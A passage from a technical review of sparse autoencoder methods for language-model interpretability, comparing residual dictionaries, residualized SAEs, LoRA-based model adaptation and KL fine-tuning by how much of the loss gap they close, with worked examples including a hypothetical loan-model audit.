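O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, dropped the general-purpose SAE and trained new SAEs on Gemma 2 models using only about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than published SAEs for the same models, across all values of L0. The text had a uniform format, which makes it easier to compress than medical writing in general. Still, the new SAEs weren't trained on another SAE's error, so a gain of this size doesn't require a residual target. A linear function of the activation also predicted less of the new SAEs' error, which fits Engels and colleagues'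 account of linear error as mostly concepts that a dictionary hasn't learned.

SAE Boost therefore looks like a good way to add new data without losing the old dictionary. The comparisons with alternative methods report only explained variance and L0, so it is unknown whether SAE Boost removes more functional error than they do. A larger gain in explained variance doesn't always come with a larger drop in loss. On Llama, explained variance rose more on UN debates (by 0.088) than on Russian (by 0.056), but the loss fell more on Russian.

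### Whether the added latents are new

If a residual dictionary captures what the first SAE missed, its directions should differ from the first SAE's. Koriagin and colleagues compared each latent added for UN debates with the original direction closest to it by cosine similarity. SAE Boost's latents were less similar to the original ones than the latents added by the extended dictionary or by stitching were.

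Some of this difference follows from the method. When an SAE's active latents have the best possible sizes, the remaining error is perpendicular to their directions, because otherwise changing one of the sizes would reduce it. Latents trained on that error therefore tend to differ in direction from the old ones, whatever the new latents represent. In an extended dictionary, a new latent can replace an old one among the active latents, and it will then resemble the one it replaced. Stitched latents also resemble old latents because they started out as old latents.

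The latents' labels are more informative. For five latents added for chemistry, the researchers listed the three nearest latents in the frozen SAE. The three nearest to a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Those nearest to a latent for hydrogen responded to personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. But the neighbours of a latent for energy values in chemistry included latents for chemical reaction terms and discussions of physics, so the frozen SAE already had something close. Five chosen examples are too few to establish how many of the 1,024 added latents are new. Automated tests did rate the added latents as somewhat easier to interpret than the old ones.

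### The target is still squared error

SAE Boost trains the second dictionary to reconstruct the first one's error, but it doesn't change the training loss. A second dictionary with few latents will therefore learn the largest parts of that error first, even if they have little effect on the language model's output.

Take an activation x = (5, 1, 0.2) that the first SAE reconstructs as (5, 0, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1, 0.2). Let F = diag(1, 0.1, 100) in the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, so that the output is by far the most sensitive to the last coordinate. A second dictionary with room for one more component can remove either the middle part of the error or the last:

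| | Squared error | Approximate KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE alone | 1.04 | 2.05 |
| Middle component removed | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Last component removed | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Removing the middle component eliminates 96% of the squared error and only 2.4% of the KL divergence. Removing the last does the reverse.

This example is extreme. In practice, the spliced models' losses fell substantially, which suggests that the first SAEs missed so much of the new domains that any large correction would include things the models used. The mismatch should matter more on familiar text, where the first SAEs miss less.

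An obvious remedy is to combine the two approaches by freezing the first SAE, splicing x̂ + ê into the model and training only the second dictionary on the KL divergence. The old latents would keep their labels, and training would use the new ones where they most improve the output. Nobody seems to have published such a dictionary. Training it would require unshuffled text and passes through the model, as other end-to-end training does, and with so few latents the dictionary might learn shortcuts to the right prediction instead of the missing concepts. Briefly fine-tuning a residual dictionary on KL after training it on squared error would be a first test that takes little compute.

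### Dictionaries for linear and nonlinear error

SAE Boost changes the text and adds a second dictionary at the same time, while Engels and colleagues came closer to testing the second dictionary alone, on general text. They started with a published SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. Its linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each kind of error for about 100 million tokens.

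The SAE for linear error left 54% of its target's variance unexplained, and the one for nonlinear error left 59%. The latents learned from linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an interpretability test, in which a language model used a latent's label to predict where the latent would fire. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if linear error contains more unlearned concepts, but they are modest. A second dictionary can recover part of the error on familiar text, but since both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, most of what remains after the first SAE seems hard for any sparse dictionary to capture.

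Engels and colleagues also tested how well information from earlier in the model could predict the layer-20 error in Gemma 2. They used public SAEs to reconstruct the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs added to it, then fit a linear map from those reconstructions to the error. They predicted between 6% and 10% of the variance in the whole error and between 4% and 14% of the variance in its nonlinear part.

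That could make the error terms in a circuit diagram slightly smaller, since a known latent in an earlier layer would account for some of the previously unlabelled error. However, the measurements are shares of variance, with no test of the model's loss. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction, x̂, predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error, but partly because nonlinear error is calculated using x̂.

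### Removing what earlier layers already predict

*ReSAE* uses "residual" in a different sense. Its target is the part of an activation that can't be linearly predicted from an earlier layer, rather than another SAE's error. SAEs trained separately on different layers use many of their latents to represent the same information, carried forward from earlier layers.

Let h₁ and h₂ be a token's activations at two chosen layers. The method first fits a linear map A and an offset m that predict h₂ from h₁, using 500,000 tokens. It then trains the later SAE on what is left over:

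r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + m)

To reconstruct h₂, it puts the earlier layer's reconstruction through the same map and adds the SAE's output r̂:

ĥ₂ = Aĥ₁ + m + r̂

Subtracting this from h₂ gives

h₂ − ĥ₂ = A(h₁ − ĥ₁) + (r − r̂)

The earlier layer's error, transformed by A, passes into the later layer, which adds some of its own. In SAE Boost, the second dictionary learns to correct the first one's error. Here the second dictionary never receives that error during training, so errors can build up along the chain.

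On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these residualized SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activations as k rose from 40 to 320, while ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. But the residualized SAEs gave a lower loss at every k when each SAE received activations from the unmodified model, which is the easier of the two test modes. The researchers conclude that removing predictable structure directs the dictionary towards what the model uses.

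A simpler explanation, which the comparison doesn't exclude, is that the residualized SAE has lower loss because it can use more latents. In the easier mode, replacing the residual stream at the last of the four layers discards the effects of the earlier replacements, so everything after that point depends only on the last reconstruction. For an ordinary SAE, that reconstruction is a sum of k directions. For a residualized SAE, it also includes the latents of all three earlier layers, carried forward by the linear maps, so it can use up to 4k. A fairer test at that layer would compare a residualized SAE at k = 80 with an ordinary one at k = 320. The extra latents do make the residualized SAE's lower explained variance more surprising.

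In the harder mode, where earlier replacements affect later ones, ordinary SAEs did better on Pythia at low k, but residualized SAEs did better at k = 160 and 320. On Gemma 2 9B, with k = 160 and four to seven layers replaced, residualized SAEs had a loss gap of 0.74 to 1.09 nats, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. This cuts the gap by at least half, although a gap of 0.74 nats still doubles the model's perplexity.

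At k = 40 on Pythia, a classifier using five latents was right 87.9% of the time with residualized SAEs and 84.9% with ordinary ones. But switching off latents to remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, usually worked better with ordinary SAEs. A latent that represents only what is new at its layer may miss information from earlier layers that the model still uses.

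## Fine-tuning the model to fit a fixed dictionary

Model adaptation keeps the dictionary fixed and fine-tunes the language model so that the layers after the SAE predict better from the imperfect activation x̂. A residual dictionary instead adds latents to improve the reconstruction and leaves the language model unchanged. On public SAEs for Gemma 2 models, adaptation with only 15 million training tokens closes 30% to 55% of the loss gap. The drawback is that the resulting explanation describes a slightly different model from the one the researcher started with.

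### Training the model and the dictionary together

The first attempts trained the model and the dictionary together. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserted a codebook, which is a list of vectors called codes, at every layer of a pretrained model. The codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each code is either on or off, unlike an SAE latent, which also has a size.

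They then fine-tuned the model and the codes on the ordinary next-token loss, plus a squared error that pulled the chosen codes towards the activations. They stopped the squared error's gradient from reaching the model because they found it would damage the model's capabilities.

On Wikipedia text, a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 nats without codebooks. With a codebook on every attention head, the loss was 2.74 with eight active codes per codebook and 2.55 with 64. The eight-code loss was about the same as that of a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks (2.72). Performance was significantly worse in preliminary experiments that kept the language model fixed, but those experiments also dropped the next-token loss, so they don't isolate the effect of freezing the model.

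In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2024) trained a model from scratch on a loss that included the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties of SAEs at every layer. They divided each error by the length of the activation so that the model couldn't reduce the error just by shrinking its activations.

The model had four layers and 64 coordinates, and predicted Shakespeare one character at a time. Across ten pairs of training runs, splicing in an SAE with about 50 active latents usually did less damage to models trained with the extra terms, though this improvement was less reliable at layer 3. These models also had slightly lower loss without an SAE, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

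Lai and Heimersheim measured this with new SAEs trained after the model was finished. A reader had asked whether an SAE that evolved alongside its model might seem more interpretable than it was. Lai replied that the original SAEs were quite good, but only new ones could show that the model's weights had changed.

Training an SAE and a model together from scratch is impractical for anyone who wants to explain a large existing model. The method of Chen, Engels and Tegmark starts from a trained model and a trained SAE, and Lai later described it as more practical.

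### Adapting around a frozen SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark introduced this method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so a square matrix of that width has about 5.3 million entries, while an adapter of rank 64 has about 295,000. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training.

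Like plain end-to-end training, this method runs the same passage through the original model and through the model with the SAE spliced in, then compares their next-token distributions. The adapters are switched on only in the second run. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of distributions, with the original model's as the target. Backpropagation updates only the adapter weights, A and B. Because the SAE doesn't change, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Fifteen million tokens is a small fraction of what SAE training usually uses, which is why the method reaches a given loss faster than end-to-end training.

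### What the later layers can recover

If the SAE is in the residual stream and the adapters come after it, the adapted layers receive only reconstructions, for the current token and earlier ones, so they can't recover information that the SAE has removed and can only estimate it better from what is left.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a later layer adds them to get a score. The SAE keeps x₁ and drops x₂. Across the training text, x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + n, where n is independent of x₁ and has mean 0 and variance 0.05.

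| What the layer receives | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Score | Mean squared error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 0 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | x₁ | 0.30 |
| Reconstruction, after adaptation | (1.5, 1) | 1.5x₁ | 0.05 |

The adapter increases the weight on x₁ to make up for the part of x₂ that x₁ predicts. This removes 83% of the error. The remaining error is n, which no layer after the SAE can recover.

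An experiment by Karvonen suggests that much of the damage in real models is predictable in this way. He put a small trainable map straight after the SAE and left the language model unchanged. The map replaces x̂ with x̂ + UVx̂, where U and V are thin matrices like those in LoRA. Training the map gave about 60% of the improvement he got from fine-tuning the SAE itself.

A linear map in that position amounts to a change of dictionary, because

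x̂ + UVx̂ = (I + UV)(Dz + c)

which is the output of an SAE with the decoder (I + UV)D and the bias (I + UV)c. In the two-coordinate example, a dictionary that reconstructed (x₁, 0.5x₁) would give the unmodified layer the same score, 1.5x₁. So a researcher can sometimes make the same correction in the dictionary and keep the original model.

### Where the adapters can go

The type of SAE determines which layers can have adapters. A JumpReLU SAE activates every latent whose value is above a threshold, so adapters in layers before the SAE can change how many latents are active. If the threshold is 1 and three latents have values of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, only the first is active. If an earlier adapter multiplies the activation by 1.3 and the encoder has no biases, the values become 1.56, 1.17 and 1.04, and all three latents are active.

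The reconstruction then carries more information and the KL divergence probably falls, but only because the code is less sparse. The loss does not penalize this drop in sparsity, so Chen and colleagues put adapters only after JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE always has exactly k active latents, whatever the earlier layers do, so adapters can go anywhere in the model.

Only adapters before the SAE can move information into directions that the SAE preserves. In the example, a layer before the SAE could learn to write part of n into the first coordinate. Karvonen's tests with a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B suggest that this matters. Adapters in all layers did almost as well as his own method of fine-tuning the SAE, while adapters only after the SAE did much worse.

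Putting adapters only after the SAE keeps the latents' labels valid, because the SAE still receives the same activations. With adapters before it, the same text can activate different latents, so researchers would need to recheck the labels.

### Results on Gemma Scope

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They varied the SAE's sparsity, width and layer, the adapters' rank, and the language model's size.

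A sparser SAE removes more information, an SAE near the end of the model leaves fewer layers to adapt, and a low rank restricts how much each layer can change, so any of these could have limited the benefit. A larger model might also tolerate the SAE's errors differently. Adaptation still closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap across the sweeps. A gap of 0.30 nats would shrink to between about 0.14 and 0.21 nats, and in most settings at least half of the gap remains.

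Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of the full set of adapters. This is consistent with the next layer learning to correct for regular errors in x̂ while the rest of the model works much as before. If the later layers had to learn new ways of computing the answer, adapting a single layer would probably not be enough.

Adapting only one layer is also a simple way to limit how much the model changes. Every other weight keeps its original value, so any difference in how the model uses the latents must start in that layer. For most explanations, this is probably worth losing 12% of the benefit.

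### Several SAEs at once

Adaptation helps most when a researcher splices in SAEs at several layers, as tracing a circuit usually requires, and their errors compound. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured these losses:

| SAEs spliced in | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 35 and 12 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 2,500 and 16 |

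Before adaptation, the model with seven SAEs had a perplexity of about 2,500, equivalent to choosing among 2,500 equally likely tokens. We would learn very little about Llama from explaining that system. After adaptation, the loss with seven SAEs was lower than the loss with three SAEs before adaptation.

The original model's loss can't be below zero, so adaptation closed at least 31% of the gap with three SAEs and at least 64% with seven. The true shares must be higher. If the original loss were 2 nats, they would be 71% and 87%.

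These large gains may partly come from a mechanism that isn't available with one SAE, where adapters can correct only that SAE's error. With seven SAEs, the layers between two of them can also learn to change activations so that the next SAE reconstructs them better, or to compensate for errors an earlier SAE usually makes. As with Hu and colleagues' transcoders trained without the bridging losses, a low loss with all seven SAEs in place doesn't show that the adapted model would work with only two or three. Anyone studying part of the circuit should also measure the loss with only the SAEs in that part.

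### Tokens and tasks that get worse

Chen and colleagues found that the loss rose on 37% of tokens, even though the average loss fell. For example, if the loss fell by 0.2 nats on 63% of tokens and rose by 0.1 nats on the rest, the average would still fall by about 0.09 nats.

An SAE's error can lower the loss by accident, so the higher loss on 37% of tokens after adaptation doesn't mean that the adapted model is less faithful to the original on all of them. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.40, and the unadapted model with the SAE gives it 0.50. If adaptation lowers this to 0.42, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.87 nats, although the prediction is now much closer to the original's. The KL divergence on each token would be a better test of faithfulness.

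Still, these cases are probably not all harmless. The adapter in the two-coordinate example reduces the average error, but it increases the error when x₂ is near zero and x₁ is large. For example, when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the correct score is 2. The unadapted layer gives 2 and the adapted one gives 3. Correcting for a typical relationship always does some harm on text where that relationship fails, and a researcher may want to explain exactly that text.

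Chen and colleagues also tested the general capabilities of the original and adapted models, each with and without the SAE, on three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception.

They concluded that adaptation doesn't harm general capabilities, although it lowered some scores while improving others. The tests with the SAE measure what adaptation was supposed to improve. The tests without it check for side effects, because the training loss never includes the adapted model running on its own.

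### The adapted model without its SAE

The two-coordinate example shows why side effects are likely. After adaptation, the layer's weights are (1.5, 1). If the researcher removes the SAE, the layer receives x₂ again, but the adapter still corrects for the SAE's error. The layer therefore computes 1.5x₁ + x₂, which is too large by 0.5x₁. Its mean squared error is 0.25, though the original model had none.

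Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used a similar procedure, but to improve a model's reasoning. They froze a TopK SAE in the middle of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, added adapters to all layers, and trained them to minimise the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE. Then they removed the SAE and kept the adapters.

The model's average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 41.18 to 48.06 when the SAE was trained on the model's own activations. With a public SAE for the model, which is closer to the setup of Chen and colleagues, it rose to 44.99. These gains are surprising because the procedure has no obvious way to teach reasoning. If the target is the original model's own predictions, perfect training would reproduce those predictions with the SAE in place.

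The size of the effect is uncertain. The rise in the average to 48.06 included gains of ten percentage points on each of the two AIME competitions, but each competition has only 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 31.82 to 29.41. Variants of the procedure also gave quite different averages. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure at 26 different layers, using SAEs trained on a version of the model that had already had reasoning training. Every average was above 45, compared with 39.00 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers.

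Chen and colleagues always compare with the original model, but it is unclear from Wang and colleagues' formula whether the predictions without the SAE come from the original or the adapted weights. If they come from the adapted weights, training could change both sets of predictions, and the model would be less constrained to stay close to the original.

On either reading, the adapters not only fit the model to the SAE but also changed how it behaved without the SAE. Improved reasoning is useful to someone who wants a better model, but it's also a sign that an explanation of the adapted model may not apply to the original.

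### Which model the explanation describes

The main objection to model adaptation is that it changes the model's weights, so researchers study an altered version of the model they wanted to understand. Karvonen raises this objection when arguing for fine-tuning the SAE instead, noting that researchers prefer to use the unmodified model in many interpretability workflows.

Chen and colleagues reply that anyone who relies on a spliced SAE is already studying an altered model, because replacing x with x̂ changes the computation in every later layer. They argue that since some alteration is unavoidable, it's better to study the adapted model, whose predictions are closer to the original's. They can also cite the activations after the SAE, which moved slightly closer to the original's.

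The first half of this reply is right, and other researchers have built on the same idea. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the model with a spliced SAE as a proxy for the base model and proposes a framework for certifying that it is faithful. On this view, an adapted model is another proxy, and how it was made matters less than how well it passes the tests.

But the reply omits a difference between the two alterations. When a researcher splices an SAE into the original model, the only difference between the two systems is a known vector, e = x − x̂, at each token. Adding e back restores the original model exactly. The error terms in Marks and colleagues' circuit diagrams depend on this.

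After adaptation, adding the error term e back no longer recovers the original model's response. It gives the adapted model's response to the original activation, which in the example is 1.5x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Part of the difference is now in the weights, where the error term can't represent it. Adaptation brings the system closer to the original on average, but makes it harder to correct because the researcher no longer knows exactly where the difference lies.

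### Auditing a deployed model

This could matter in an audit. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor has to find out whether the model considers the applicant's neighbourhood. At some layer, x₁ represents income and x₂ represents how wealthy the neighbourhood is. A later layer adds them to get the approval score. The auditor's SAE has a latent for income but none for neighbourhood wealth.

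Before adaptation, splicing in the SAE gives scores with a mean squared error of 0.30. From this loss gap, the auditor can see that the income latent is an incomplete explanation of the model's decisions and that something important must be in the error.

After adaptation, the error falls to 0.05. With the SAE in place, the income latent now accounts for nearly all of the adapted model's score, so the auditor might reasonably report that the model relies on income. That report would be false of the model the bank uses. If two applicants have the same income but their neighbourhoods differ by 1 on this scale, the deployed model gives them scores that differ by 1, while the adapted model gives them the same score. The adapter has replaced the effect of neighbourhood with a larger effect of income, because the two usually go together.

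Changing the dictionary instead, so that it reconstructs (x₁, 0.5x₁), gives the same scores and the same error of 0.05. But the model's weights are unchanged, so an auditor who traced the income latent's effect would find that a third of it passes through the neighbourhood coordinate. That would be a reason to check whether the model uses neighbourhood independently of income, though it wouldn't prove that it does.

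In either case, the auditor can settle the question by testing the deployed model directly with applications that differ only in the address. The adapted model is useful for choosing what to test, and its lower loss gap may well lead to better choices, but the conclusion has to come from the deployed model. An auditor who has no access to the deployed model, or who takes the low loss gap as sufficient evidence, has no such check on conclusions drawn from the adapted model.

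The objection matters less in exploratory work. If a researcher wants to know roughly how models of a certain kind track grammatical number, a mechanism found in a slightly adapted Gemma model is still informative. The same is true when only one layer is adapted, because the explanation could have gone wrong in fewer places.

*SharedSAE*, which uses one dictionary for several models, can add a new language model without changing that model's weights. The dictionary stays frozen, and the stored activations of the earlier models stay exactly the same. The fitting happens between the new model and the dictionary.

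### Making the change visible

When many layers have low-rank adapters, their total effect on the activations can occupy far more than r dimensions. Each adapter acts on activations that the others have already changed, and the nonlinear steps between them spread the changes further. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) says that the adapter's effect on the activations extends across the full residual stream and that its effective rank may be much larger than r. The second point can't be right for a single matrix, because BAx is always a combination of the r columns of B.

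An ordinary adapter is also hard to read, since it adds some amount of nearly every column of B to nearly every token. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) proposes a sparse version, which replaces BAx with

B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

For any input, the adapter uses at most k columns of B. Each row of A describes a condition, and when it holds, the adapter adds the direction in the matching column of B. The adapter is therefore a small dictionary of changes, and a researcher can look up when each one applies.

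TopKLoRA trains its adapters on ordinary tasks and describes them as adding new behaviour to the model rather than reconstructing what is already there. But the same adapter could be trained to reduce the KL divergence caused by splicing in an SAE. In the bank's model, it might have an entry that increases the approval score whenever income is high. An auditor who found that entry would know the adapter was compensating for something and could investigate what the SAE had left out.

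A more radical answer is to deploy the altered model. If the bank ran the adapted model with its SAE in place, the auditor would be explaining the system that makes the decisions. The neighbourhood would have no effect of its own in that system, but the bank would have to accept the remaining loss gap on every prediction. Codebook models work this way, since the codebooks stay in the network when it runs. *TopK Language Models* (2025) builds TopK sparsity into some of the model's own layers during training, so no separate SAE is necessary. These approaches avoid the objection about changed models, but only for models trained or modified for the purpose.

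Lai sees a gap between these approaches for methods that let the SAE's features and the model's weights influence each other during training, without freezing one at a time. Such a method might recover more of the loss than adapting the model alone, because the dictionary could keep information that adapters can't restore. But it would give up the fixed labels that make model adaptation attractive.

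## How much of the loss gap each method closes

A 0.05-nat drop in loss can be most of one SAE's loss gap and a small part of another's, so it is fairer to compare methods by the share of the gap they close at the same L0. Methods that use the model's output close about a fifth to three fifths of the gap. The published numbers for residual dictionaries aren't enough to calculate this share.

Such differences barely change loss recovered in real SAEs either. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for a public SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lists a loss of 2.94 nats without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 with the activation ablated. The gap is 0.11 nats, and loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) ÷ (12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99. A method that closed half of this gap would reduce the loss to about 2.995, but loss recovered would still round to 0.99.

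### The methods on one scale

| Method | Model and layer | SAE type | L0 | Training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end (Braun and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | ReLU | 42.8 for the local SAE, 39.7 for this one | 410 million tokens, 2.4 times as long as local training | 57% (arithmetic) |
| End-to-end with downstream term (Braun and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | ReLU | 42.8 and 36.8 | The same | 46% (arithmetic) |
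| Short KL stage (Karvonen) | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | ReLU and TopK | Held equal | 15 to 25 million tokens after MSE training | 20–50% |
| Model adaptation (Chen and colleagues) | Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly layer 12 | JumpReLU | Unchanged | 15 million tokens, on up to 3% of the model's weights | 30–55% |
| Residual dictionary (Koriagin and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | BatchTopK added to a frozen SAE | About 5 higher | 1 billion tokens per domain | Unknown |

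The 57% comes from comparing two SAEs with similar L0. The local SAE's gap was 0.228 nats and the end-to-end SAE's was 0.099, so the share closed is (0.228 − 0.099) ÷ 0.228 = 0.57. This slightly understates the end-to-end SAE's advantage, because it used about three fewer latents per token. Extending a straight line through the local SAEs at L0 values of 42.8 and 69.4 down to 39.7 gives a local gap of about 0.238 nats, which raises the share to 58%. The same correction raises the share for the version with the downstream term from 46% to about 50%.

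"Closed" also means something different in the end-to-end rows, where the local SAE was replaced by another dictionary rather than improved. The local SAE was easier to beat than the SAEs in the other rows, and at layer 10 the end-to-end method closed only 35% of the gap.

The short KL stage and model adaptation started from different SAEs, so the methods aren't necessarily equally good even though their ranges overlap almost completely. Chen and colleagues closed the largest shares of the gap with SAEs that had few active latents, with narrow SAEs and with larger language models. They suggest this may simply be because these SAEs had larger gaps to begin with. After adaptation, gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats remained.

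For SAE Boost, the unmodified models' losses are missing, so only minimum shares can be calculated. On chemistry, the fall in Qwen's loss would close 31% of the gap if the unmodified model's loss were 0.40 nats, and 50% if it were 0.60. Koriagin and colleagues describe their loss column as the change caused by splicing in the SAE. If so, the values are already gaps and the share is 18%. That description is probably a mistake, and the values look much more like total losses. The value for Qwen on general text is 2.385, and a gap that large would multiply the model's perplexity by about 11, though the SAE explains 72% of the variance. Even with the missing loss, the comparison would not be at matched sparsity, because the L0 also rose by about five.

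### Adaptation against end-to-end training

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen and colleagues compared the training time of their method with that of end-to-end training. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, some on MSE and some on KL divergence alone. Training ran for 2 billion tokens on Gemma and 4 billion on Llama. After each tenth of the MSE training, they adapted the language model to the current SAE with rank-64 adapters on all layers. The hours in the adaptation column evidently include the SAE's training up to that point.

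| Model | Target loss (nats) | MSE training, then adaptation | End-to-end training | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours | 3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.59 | 12 hours | 79 hours | 7 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 12 hours | 148 hours | 12 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours | 20 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours | 10 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.72 | 12 hours | 113 hours | 9 times |
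| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.71 | 19 hours | 135 hours | 7 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours | 2 times |

On Gemma, adaptation takes 12 hours for every target loss, probably because the earliest adapted checkpoint already met all four targets. The speed-up grows from 3 to 20 times at lower targets only because end-to-end training takes longer to reach them. On Llama, the speed-up shrinks as the target falls. Adaptation never got below 2.70 on Llama, so there is no speed-up for lower targets, while end-to-end training reached 2.67 after 213 hours. Adaptation went lower on Gemma, to 2.55. The reported speed-ups of 3 to 20 times on Gemma and 2 to 10 times on Llama therefore depend heavily on the choice of target losses.

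Plain MSE training also did better in this comparison than the results on GPT-2 small would suggest. On Gemma, it reached a loss of 2.60 nats in 59 hours without using the model's output, while end-to-end training reached the same loss in 37 hours. MSE training never reached 2.59, and end-to-end training reached 2.57, so their final losses differed by only about 0.02 to 0.03 nats. These differences can't be converted into shares of the gap without the original model's loss on the same text.

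The comparison may underestimate end-to-end training. Chen and colleagues stopped training the end-to-end SAEs after more than a week and say the SAEs may not have converged. The learning rates came from Gao and colleagues' work on TopK SAEs trained on MSE, and nobody tuned them for the KL divergence. A better learning rate could shrink the speed-ups, or let end-to-end training overtake adaptation on Gemma as it did on Llama.

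Chen and colleagues attribute the speed to changing the whole model, which gives training many more ways to lower the loss. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that adapting a single layer gives 88% of the benefit. A simpler explanation is that most of the training can use MSE, which takes little compute per token, so only a short stage needs the model's output. On Gemma, adaptation required about 130 times fewer backward passes through the language model than end-to-end training, which is just the ratio of 2 billion tokens to 15 million.

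Karvonen's short KL stage supports the simpler explanation, because it did not change the language model and still matched, in most settings, training on both terms from start to finish. He expects it to save more than 90% of the training time when the language model is larger or when a lab trains several SAEs on the same stored activations. Braun and colleagues also suggested starting end-to-end training from a local SAE to save time. If most of the speed comes from a first stage that takes little compute, the speed isn't a reason to prefer changing the language model over changing the SAE.

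### KL fine-tuning against LoRA

Karvonen compared fine-tuning an SAE with training LoRA adapters around it. The comparison used one TopK SAE with 80 active latents and a width of about 65,000, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All runs used 25 million tokens and the same initial learning rate, which fell to zero. Fine-tuning the SAE gave a slightly lower loss than adapters on all layers, and a much lower loss than adapters only on the layers after the SAE. It was also a little quicker.

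Fine-tuning's narrow win over adapters on all layers is weak evidence that it works better. Karvonen's adapters had a rank of 16. Chen and colleagues used 64 for their comparison with end-to-end training, and found that a higher rank reliably lowers the final loss. Fine-tuning an SAE of this size updates about 300 million weights, many times more than the adapters contain. Adapters also often train best at a higher learning rate than full weight matrices do, but Karvonen used the same rate for both. Chen and colleagues' adapters were still improving after 15 million tokens, and they used 100 million for Llama. With a higher rank and a longer run, adapters could easily do better than fine-tuning.

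The difference in objectives probably matters less, since the MSE term in the SAE's fine-tuning hardly affects its validation loss.

The improvement over adapters placed after the SAE is more convincing because it is larger and because raising the adapters' rank would be less likely to reverse it, since they can't restore what the SAE drops at any rank.

Chen and colleagues got their 30–55% with this weaker arrangement, because they were adapting to JumpReLU SAEs. The short KL stage might therefore have closed more of the gap on the same SAEs. Nobody has published that comparison, and each existing comparison favoured the method its researchers were proposing.

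### Whether the gains add up

Karvonen reports that combining these methods adds very little, which suggests that they repair mostly the same errors. In his most detailed test, he fine-tuned the SAE and then trained a small map placed directly after it, either linear or a two-layer ReLU network. Either map alone gave about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding one after fine-tuning gave almost no further gain.

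This outcome was almost guaranteed for the linear map, because applying one is equivalent to changing the SAE's dictionary, which fine-tuning can already do. Once fine-tuning reaches a point where no small change to D or c lowers the loss, a small linear correction can't lower it either, whatever the errors were.

The two-layer network is a better test because its ReLU units can make corrections that no change to the decoder can reproduce. It also added little after fine-tuning, which suggests that a small nonlinear correction of x̂ can repair little of the remaining error. The most informative combination to test would be LoRA adapters in the language model around an SAE that has already had its KL stage. Karvonen's summary includes LoRA among the methods whose gains aren't additive, but the experiment he describes in detail covers only the two small maps.

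The rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning, is much more restricted. For the decoder, it adds a product BA to D, where B has two columns and A has two rows:

x̂ = (D + BA)z + c = Dz + c + B(Az)

The correction B(Az) lies in the plane spanned by the two columns of B. Each latent has two coefficients in A, which set how far it moves the reconstruction along each column. For this SAE, the update has about 136,000 trainable parameters, compared with 151 million in the decoder. A rank-2 change to the encoder is less restrictive, because it can alter which latents are active and so change the reconstruction in any direction.

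### One shared error, or several

Karvonen infers from these results that SAEs trained on MSE share an easily corrected source of error, and that each method removes it. This would explain why combining the methods helps less than the sum of their separate gains, why such small updates work, and why 25 million tokens are enough. The inference is reasonable, but other explanations fit most of the evidence.

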